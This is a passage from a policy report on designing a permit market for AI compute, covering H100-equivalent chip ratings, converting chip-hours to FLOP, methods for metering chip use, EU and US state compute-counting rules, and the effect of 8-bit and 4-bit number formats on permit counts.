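| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

In the FP8 row, 1,979 trillion operations per second equal 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second, and 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The BF16 row gives the same result because the chip handles numbers twice as long at half the speed. Starting from the rounded figure of 989 gives 15,824 instead. The FP64 speed doesn't include sparsity, so it doesn't need to be halved.

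A chip's rating in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,832. A shipment can be rated the same way, since exporters add up the TPP of its chips when they apply for a licence, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For example, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) exempts shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient, which is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

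Other institutions have mixed these methods. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* multiplies speed by bit width, much as BIS does. But for its database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI divides a cluster's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit speed. It warns that the result "isn't a well defined measurement" and makes less sense for machines from before about 2021.

The method can also mislead for newer machines. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that began operating in 2022, has 37,632 AMD chips, which are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. The database rates it at 7,283 H100e because it compares Frontier's speed of 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with the H100's 8-bit speed. Comparing both machines at 16 bits would give about 14,600. Multiplying speed by bit length, as TPP does, also gives about 14,600, because it counts a 16-bit operation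 as two 8-bit ones. Frontier's owner would therefore need twice as many permits under either of these methods as under the database's.

### Eight chips compared

The table rates eight chips under the three main conventions. Speeds are dense and in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | TPP | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
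| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,300 | 4,600 | 36,800 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 | 5,120 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

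Only the H100's row comes straight from a manufacturer's data sheet. The A100's 8-bit speed comes from Epoch AI's methodology for its sales estimates, which also cites the research firm Bernstein for the TPP of the H20 and the Ascend. The TPU's 8-bit speed is calculated from Epoch AI's ratio of 2.3. The remaining figures for these four chips assume that speed doubles when bit length halves. The H200's row assumes the same arithmetic speed as the H100, since the H200 differs mainly in having more memory. The B200 and B300 figures are the ones usually quoted. A regulator would have to check all of these rows against the manufacturers' data sheets before issuing permits.

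Seven of the eight chips get the same rating under every convention, as Epoch AI's remark about number formats suggests. The B300 is the exception because of its speed in 4-bit arithmetic. The B200 does about 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, twice its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is 36,000 in either format. For the B300, Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed to about 13,500 trillion and left the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. The B300's TPP at 4 bits is therefore 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. Since the rule takes the highest TPP, the chip's rating rises from 2.3 to 3.4 H100e.

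A looser convention would compare each chip's highest speed in any format with the H100's highest speed. This would raise the B300's rating further, to 6.8 H100e (13,500 divided by 1,979). A company with 10,000 B300s would need about 23,000 permits at 8 or 16 bits, 34,000 under TPP, and 68,000 under this convention. The right figure depends on how useful 4-bit operations are compared with longer ones. A company that trained its models only in 16-bit arithmetic would get no benefit from the extra 11,000 permits that TPP required.

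The B300 also shows why a regulator should look up dense speeds instead of halving the advertised ones. Its 4-bit speed is usually given as 18,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 13,500 trillion without, so sparsity adds only a third. Halving 18,000 would give 9,000, which would wrongly rate the B300 as no faster than the B200.

Most B200 and B300 chips go into systems, called GB200 and GB300, that combine them with Nvidia's own CPUs. Epoch AI notes that these systems have a rated speed per GPU about 10% higher than the standalone chips. A regulator that used the standalone rating for every B200 would underestimate the computing power of most large installations.

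### Converting between chip-hours and FLOP

Permits for hardware use would be in H100e-hours, while most proposed limits on training runs are in FLOP. To convert one to the other, a regulator has to multiply speed by time. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, an H100 running at its peak for an hour does

989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Real training runs don't reach the peak, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. If utilisation is 40%, an assumption used here for illustration, an H100e-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For a run of C FLOP at utilisation u, the number of H100e-hours is

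H100e-hours = C / (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × u)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation therefore takes about 70 million H100e-hours. With 100,000 H100s, that is 702 hours, or about 29 days. The table shows the same conversion for other limits and run sizes mentioned earlier.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H100e-hours at 40% utilisation | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval needed above this | 7,000 | 4 minutes |
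| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: prohibited above this | 700,000 | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110: reporting threshold | 70 million | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | Bornstein and Bedi: size the largest runs are approaching | 700 million | 290 days |

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold worldwide have a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100e. If all of them could work on one training run at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five hours.

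The number of H100e-hours a run takes depends on utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million H100e-hours at 30% utilisation and about 56 million at 50%. Within that range of utilisation, a run that used 70 million H100e-hours could be anywhere from about 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a regulator who knew only the hours could not narrow it down further. A developer can also do more computing under a limit on H100e-hours by improving its utilisation. Going from 40% to 50% gives it a quarter more FLOP for the same number of permits.

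The conversion also depends on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ per hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need 35 million H100e-hours instead of 70 million, assuming the same utilisation. The H100 counts as one H100e in either format, but it can perform twice as many operations per hour in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A law that converts between operations and H100e-hours therefore has to fix the number format or count an 8-bit operation as less than a 16-bit one.

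Converting a TPP-based rating into FLOP can overstate the work a chip does. Under TPP, running a B300 for an hour uses 3.4 H100e-hours. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's 16-bit speed, that converts to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at peak. But the B300's 16-bit speed is only 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so it can do at most 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour of 16-bit training. The converted figure is about 50% too high because the B300's rating is based on its 4-bit speed.

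### What the unit does well

The inputs to the H100-equivalent are mostly public, so a company can find out how many permits a chip will need before buying it, and a rival or journalist can check the company's arithmetic. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of a whole country or industry. Epoch AI does this by using financial reports and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each maker has sold, then multiplying each number by the chip's rating. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents because people find a familiar chip easier to picture than a very large number of operations per second.

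The unit is also easy to calculate. Each model of chip needs only one rating, which applies to every copy. The regulator doesn't have to run a test program on each chip, hire engineers to interpret the results or repeat the test whenever the software improves.

Once the convention is fixed, two officials who read the same data sheet will get the same rating, because it is based on the chip's theoretical peak performance. If the rating depended on a performance test instead, companies would argue over which program to use and how well to tune it, and an owner who wanted a low rating would have a reason to tune it badly. The theoretical peak is also an upper limit on what the chip can do in a given format, which suits a regulator who is more worried about undercounting than overcounting.

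This simple measure is incomplete because peak speed is only part of what makes a chip useful. Epoch AI calls its own measure an "imperfect proxy" for real performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If those estimates are right, the average H100-equivalent could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work at the end of the year as at the start, and a cap set in H100-equivalents would not have accounted for the increase.

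American regulators had a similar problem with an older unit of computer speed, which they replaced. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that, under the old unit, machines built from cheap, mass-market processors had come to rank about the same as specialised high-performance computers, which mattered more to national security.

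The unit's accuracy also depends on the manufacturers' data sheets. The TPP rule uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, which works well for Nvidia because it publishes detailed specifications. Public figures for Chinese chips are less reliable. Epoch AI found 16-bit speeds between 280 and 400 trillion FLOP/s for different variants of the Ascend 910B, which would put the chip between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit speed.

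The published figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, conflict. Press reports give an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, which makes it 0.26 H100e, and a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion, which makes it 0.35. Bernstein puts its TPP at 4,493, or 0.28 H100e. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion would by itself give a TPP of 5,520. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure and estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of the chips in 2025. Together those chips equal about 29,000 to 38,000 H100e, depending on which speed is correct. A permit regulator could resolve the conflict by requiring makers to file certified specifications and by testing a few chips to see whether they run faster than their makers claim.

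## How permit use would be metered

A chip's rating determines how many H100-equivalents it counts as. To calculate how many permits a firm owes, a regulator must also know how many chips the firm holds, how long it runs them, or how many operations it uses in a training run, depending on what the permits cover.

Researchers have studied these measurements mainly as ways to verify treaties between rival countries and to enforce laws that apply to models above a compute threshold. Enforcing a threshold requires much less precise measurement than running a permit market. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP treats training runs of 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP alike, but in a permit market the larger run would require twice as many permits.

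| Meter | What it measures | Likely error | What the regulator learns about the firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips held | Small for declared chips, unknown for hidden ones | Size and location of its data centres | Sales records exist, a full register doesn't |
| Cloud billing | Chip-hours rented | Small for hours, up to threefold after conversion to FLOP | Timing and scale of its projects | In daily use for billing |
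| Power readings | Electricity drawn | No agreed figure | When its chips are busy | Meters exist, a standard conversion to chip-hours doesn't |
| Counters on the chip | Activity of each chip | No agreed figure | Its efficiency and perhaps the type of work | Operators use them, tamper-proof versions are proposals |
| Recording and re-running work | Whether declared work took place | No agreed figure | Details of the work, unless the system hides them | Research proposals |
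| Calculation from the model's design | FLOP in a run | Differs from hardware estimates by a factor of 1.4 on average | Model size and amount of training data | Developers and researchers use it |

### Registers of chips

A stock permit needs a register. Chipmakers would report each sale, with the chips' serial numbers and the buyer's name. Buyers would declare where they had installed the chips, and the regulator would look for sold chips that nobody had declared. Suppose the records show that Birch has bought 12,000 chips. It declares 11,200 in its data centres, 300 in storage and 400 resold to another firm. Birch must explain the missing 100, and the regulator checks that the other firm has declared the 400.

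*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes physical inspections and continuous monitoring to confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre. At a large site, an inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If 1% of the declared chips are somewhere else, a random check of n serial numbers will expose at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 chips.

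Such a check can't find a site that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites through the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, which a large cluster needs as well as chips. It also suggests verifying the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities, which could show whether a building has hidden rooms. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with public information, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. They consider satellite images and energy tracking more intrusive, and perhaps best kept for high-risk firms that regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

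A register that covers one country or region will miss most of the world's chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even the EU would need other governments' help. The register would also be less reliable for chips sold before it began, because the regulator would have to reconstruct who owned them.

### Billing records, renting and idle time

Cloud companies bill customers by the GPU-hour, and Erben and colleagues note that these companies also hold technical data from monitoring performance. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model, and the cloud company can see this without reading the customer's code.

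Billing records work well for a permit that covers H100e-hours but less well for one that covers FLOP, because a bill doesn't show utilisation. Erben and colleagues say utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, so one customer could perform three times as many operations as another with the same bill.

Renting also creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a cloud company owns 20,000 chips and leases 8,000 to a reseller, which leases 5,000 of those to Birch. If each of them declares every chip it owns or leases, the total is 33,000. A stock scheme can avoid this by charging only the owner. A flow scheme could charge whoever ran the work and make the owner account for the hours that nobody rented.

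Over a 30-day month, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours, so the hours that the cloud company rents out, uses itself and reports as idle would have to add up to that total. A company that wanted to hide some of its use would therefore have to overstate its idle time.

The regulator could avoid the problem by charging for idle hours too, but then a firm would save nothing by switching its chips off. If idle hours are free, someone has to verify that the chips were idle. Broken chips raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. If each failure put one chip out of action for a week, about 340 would be out at any time. Exempting them would be fair, but it would give the owner a reason to report working chips as broken.

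The records would be least reliable where the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, because there would be no separate seller with an interest in billing accurately. The regulator may also lack clear legal power to obtain them. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data, and suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud provider for records to prove compliance.

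### Power readings and counters on the chip

Electricity use offers a rough check on idle time. At the earlier figure of 1.25 kilowatts per H100, 20,000 chips running continuously would use 18,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner says the chips were idle half the time but the meter shows 17,500 megawatt-hours, the claim is probably false.

A middling figure is harder to interpret. A reading of 13,500 megawatt-hours could mean three-quarters of the chips ran at full power, or all of them ran at a lighter load. The estimate also depends on the assumed power per chip. If the chips and their supporting equipment actually draw 1.4 kilowatts each, an inspector who assumes 1.25 will overestimate the number of chips in use by 12%.

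*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the chips' power draw could help distinguish developing a model from deploying it to users. This would help a scheme that caps only training or only inference, though a regulator would need to test how often the method misclassified work before basing a bill on it.

Counters on the chip give more detail. They already record how busy a GPU is, and operators use them to find faults and waste. Erben and colleagues point out that the usual measure can't separate two programs that share a chip, so it doesn't show how much of the activity was training rather than inference. Collecting a log from every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would also be unwieldy, and they suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster.

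A regulator would also have to trust the counters, even though the firm that owes the permits controls the machines that report the counts. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips would log their own activity, inspectors would read the logs, and regulators would monitor the chip supply chain. They say the technology isn't available yet and that using it widely would require cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers.

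Two papers from June 2026 propose methods meant to avoid relying on the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world by making a "fingerprint" of everything that crosses it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of data, and if the data is later altered, it will no longer produce the same code. The fingerprints would provide evidence for other checks on what the cluster had done.

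*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines similar recordings with recomputation. The operator declares what work its cluster did, and some of that work is then run again on other computers. If the results match the recorded ones, the declaration was probably true. Since neither side trusts the other's machines, each would supply its own, and they would compare results under rules that protected confidential information. The system is meant to be quick to add to existing data centres, but it is a proposal for debate.

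Re-running a job can confirm that it took place, but not that the cluster did nothing else. To check that, the regulator would also have to compare the declared jobs with the capacity of the site's registered chips. If the declared jobs would take 9 million chip-hours and the chips could provide 14.4 million, the remaining 5.4 million were either idle or used for something the operator didn't declare. Power readings could then help the regulator tell which.

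### Two ways to count a training run

For a limit on training runs, the regulator needs the total number of operations. One formula calculates it from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about 2P operations, as in inference. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4P more, for a total of about 6P per token. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, P should include only those.

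The other formula uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in the number format used, and U is utilisation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, can serve as an example. Erben and colleagues calculate its training total as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the first formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

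6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s. Assume, for illustration, that they ran for 80 days, or 6.9 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

16,384 × (6.9 × 10⁶) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 18% higher. At 2 dollars per H100e-hour and the same 40% utilisation, the difference would be worth about 10 million dollars in permits. Part of the difference arises because the first formula leaves out some extra work that long texts require. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed formula gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

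They also compared the two methods for 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research that they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. One possible cause is that developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If a developer recalculated all of them, each token would take another 2P operations, so the chips would do 8P operations per token rather than the 6P in the formula.

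Utilisation is the hardest of the hardware figures to check. Developers often calculate it by comparing the number of tokens they process per second with the number the chips could process at peak speed. But converting tokens into operations requires knowing the model's design, so the hardware formula can repeat the first formula's result, and agreement between the two would then prove very little. A regulator would need an independent figure for utilisation, perhaps from counters on the chip.

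Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. (The guidance annexed to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but here both give about 4.1 × 10²⁵.) Averaging works for a threshold, but in a market a developer could cut its bill by 29% by halving one estimate. If the regulator charged for the higher estimate, the developer would have to understate both.

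When cross-checking the estimates, they would treat a tenfold gap as implausible, which is far too loose a test when every unit has a price. They also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its performance and investigating models that do unusually well for the amount reported. That could expose a hidden training run, but it would also cast suspicion on developers who had simply found more efficient methods.

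The hardware method reveals less about the developer. Firms often treat a model's size and the amount of its training data as trade secrets, while the number of chips and the length of a run are usually less sensitive and easier for outsiders to estimate. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method as the main one for regulation for these reasons and because it works for any training technique.

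### Counting rules in the EU and American states

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model may pose "systemic risk" and so needs stricter oversight. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They may use either formula, or another method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

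American state laws are less detailed. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words. An amendment removed New York's planned cost threshold and its planned test for models that learn from the outputs of larger ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

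Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law has the same threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, also counts the original run plus material modifications. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law, unlike the other two, requires an independent compliance audit every year. A permit regulator could use similar audits to check compute counts.

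| | EU guidelines | Joint Research Centre study | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | Recommends 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Usually doesn't count if other models could reuse the data | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count | Not mentioned |
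| Number format | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Includes integer operations, no weighting |
| Permitted error | 30% | Recommends allowing a margin | Not mentioned |

None of these rules gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that number format has little effect on a model's capability when the number of operations is the same.

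The 30% margin, set for a threshold law, is too wide for metering permits. A developer that has used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 10²⁶ and stay within the margin. If every firm did that, a cap of 100 million permits would allow 130 million permits' worth of computing. Deliberate underreporting would break the guidelines, which require the developer's "best judgement", but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a low figure was deliberate.

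Even 30% may be hard to achieve without good records. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation between 20% and 60% would give a total between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from January 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it.

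### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that AI models produce. The Commission wants them to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it would have to count the compute for all 100.

Suppose a developer trains a model with P parameters on synthetic data generated by another model of the same size. Generating a token takes about 2P operations, so generating ten for each one kept takes 20P. Training on the kept token takes another 6P. The Commission would count 26P and Erben and colleagues would generally count 6P, so the developer could owe more than four times as many permits under the Commission's rule. The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because others may be unable to tell it from ordinary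 public data. The developer could therefore cut its count from 26P to 6P by publishing the data, without doing any less computing.

Erben and colleagues make an exception for data that depends on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Finding each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computing.

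Whether permits should cover generating training data depends on the rest of the scheme. If firms already need permits for inference, counting data generation as training too would require them to use permits twice for the same computing. If the cap covers only training, excluding data generation would let developers move much of their computing outside the cap. A flow permit for all chip use avoids the question, because an hour of a chip's use requires the same number of permits whatever the chip is doing.

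### Retrained and merged models

Threshold laws count all the compute that has gone into a model so far. That makes sense for judging how capable the model might be, but in a permit market it would count the same compute more than once. Suppose a developer uses 100 million H100e-hours to train a base model, then 5 million more to make each of ten specialised versions. The developer has used 150 million H100e-hours. Each version has a cumulative total of 105 million, and the ten totals add up to 1,050 million because each includes the 100 million used for the base model.

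A regulator would therefore have to keep two records, one of a model's cumulative compute and one of the compute already covered by surrendered permits. It would use the first to decide whether a version crosses a threshold, and the second to require permits only for compute added since the developer last surrendered them. If one firm retrained another's model, the second record would also have to show that the original developer had surrendered permits for its own run.

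Merging models causes a similar problem. The Commission tells developers who combine existing models to include the compute used to train all the weights they used. Erben and colleagues would often add up this compute too, counting any shared base model once. But when a developer joins ready-made models into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's training compute. Joining ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each this way would make a model of 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10²⁵ under theirs. They accept that developers could exploit their rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that began to happen.

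### Splitting runs to stay below a threshold

If every H100e-hour needs a permit, a developer gains nothing by splitting a run, because the two halves need as many permits as the whole. Splitting helps only when small runs or small users are exempt. In that case, the developer might divide the work into stages, spread it across several companies or rent from several cloud providers.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover training done in stages by adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. They may be less effective when related companies share the work. California and New York define a frontier developer by how much computing power a "person" has used or intends to use on the model. Both laws combine the revenue of affiliated companies when deciding which developers count as large, but the compute test doesn't mention affiliates. A court might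 still treat a subsidiary's training as its parent's. A permit law could remove the doubt by adding up all the compute that affiliated companies use on the same model.

To catch a developer that spreads its work across cloud providers, the regulator would have to match the providers' records. Erben and colleagues suggest rules like those that require banks to identify their customers. Cloud companies would identify anyone who could use more than a set amount of compute, and the customer's ultimate owner. That limit would have to be well below the permit threshold, or a customer could stay under it at every provider and still exceed the permit threshold overall. The regulator would also need to watch small sites, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may become able to link many of them for one large run.

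Cloud companies could also surrender permits for every hour they rent out and pass on the cost. Small customers would not need a permit account, and no customer would save anything by dividing its work. This would suit a cap on all computing, but for a cap on high-stakes training alone, the regulator would still have to find out which hours belonged to the same run.

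## Number formats: when operations are not alike

Compute-threshold laws count every operation equally, while the American chip rating, total processing performance (TPP), counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. A permit market needs one of these rules or a better one. The choice matters more as AI developers move to shorter number formats.

### How a format divides its bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, the exponent 23 gives the size and the digits 6.02 give the detail. A chip does the same in base two, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits, called the mantissa. More exponent bits give a format more range, so it can hold both larger and smaller numbers, while more mantissa bits make it more precise by putting neighbouring values closer together.

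| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Distinct values from 1 up to just below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8, version E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

FP4 can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. The numbers inside a model don't fit that list, so chips store them in small blocks with a shared scale. If a block includes 12, 5.4, 1.3 and 0.2, dividing by a scale of 2 gives 6, 2.7, 0.65 and 0.1, which round to 6, 3, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying by 2 again gives 12, 6, 1 and 0. If the largest number had been 120, the scale would have been 20, and 5.4 would have come back as 10 and 1.3 as 0. A single unusually large number can therefore make the other numbers in its block much less accurate.

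Formats differ in how they set the scale. MXFP4, an open industry format, gives each block of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer 8-bit scale, plus one more scale for the whole table of numbers. Both are called 4-bit formats, but counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes up 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes up 4.5. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, finds that models train consistently better in NVFP4 than in MXFP4.

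### Why shorter numbers are faster

A chip multiplies two mantissas as in long multiplication, pairing each digit of one with each digit of the other. BF16 has eight significant digits, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so it needs 8 × 8 = 64 one-digit products. E4M3 needs 16 and FP4 only 4. Fewer products allow smaller multipliers, so more of them fit on the chip. The circuits that add up the products shrink much less, because they usually work with longer numbers whatever the input format.

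Shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic, because the chips have to read a model's weights repeatedly. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in BF16, 405 in FP8 and about 228 in NVFP4.

A chip can gain from a shorter number format even if it can't do arithmetic in that format. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, trained a 671-billion-weight model on Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. Hopper has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so they stored and sent some intermediate results in 4 bits and did the arithmetic in longer formats. Training speed rose by 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second on each GPU, while the chip's H100e rating and TPP stayed the same.

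### The effect on permits

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic cuts the earlier example run of 10²⁶ operations from 70 million H100e-hours to 35 million. If each H100e-hour needs a 2-dollar permit, the developer saves 70 million dollars on permits. If permits are counted in FLOP, the developer saves nothing on them, because the run still takes 10²⁶ operations.

Real savings are smaller, since part of a run doesn't speed up. If a share s of the running time is spent on operations that become k times as fast, the run takes (1 − s) + s/k of its original time. If s is 80% and k is 2, the 70 million hours fall to 42 million.

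The gap between theoretical and actual speed-ups can be much wider in 4-bit training. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a model with 4 billion weights, reports an overall speed-up of only about 20% over BF16, although Nvidia's current chips do 4-bit arithmetic at least four times as fast. A fourfold speed-up on 22% of the original running time would have produced the same result. Larger models probably gain more, because big matrix multiplications take up a larger share of their running time.

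A cap in H100e-hours therefore loosens whenever developers adopt a shorter format, by an amount that depends on their software. This matters little if the cap is meant to limit hardware or electricity, but if the aim is to limit how capable models become, the regulator needs to know how much an 8-bit or 4-bit operation contributes to training.

### Evidence from 8-bit training

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens, largely in 8-bit arithmetic. To compare this with 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, its engineers trained smaller models in both formats. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes as 16 and 230 billion weights, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives their training data as about a trillion tokens each. The 8-bit versions' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25%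 of the 16-bit versions'. DeepSeek considers that difference no larger than the random variation between runs.

The result took considerable engineering. Hopper chips kept only about 14 bits when they added up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test that summed 4,096 products. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code that moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes the need for such code as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods had not been stable enough to save money. Better software made the chip's 8-bit operations more useful without any change to its data sheet.

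### Evidence from 4-bit training

Most of the published evidence on 4-bit training comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-weight model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a far larger one, which Nvidia calls the largest stable demonstration of 4-bit training so far. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several methods on two smaller models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the rival chipmaker AMD, tested the open MXFP4 format in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*.

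| Experiment | Weights | Tokens | Loss gap | Main parts kept in longer formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 8-bit tests | 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | under 0.25% v. BF16 | Embeddings, output layer, attention, choice of experts |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then slightly above 1.5%, v. FP8 | 16% of linear layers, embeddings, output layer, attention |
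| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% v. BF16 | Last 15% of the network |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% v. BF16 | Last 15% of the network |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average v. BF16 | Last 15% of the network, embeddings, attention and several others |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | about 2 billion | 0.2% v. BF16 | Output layer, choice of experts |

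("Active" weights are those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Linear layers multiply their inputs by weights, and embeddings turn tokens into lists of numbers.)

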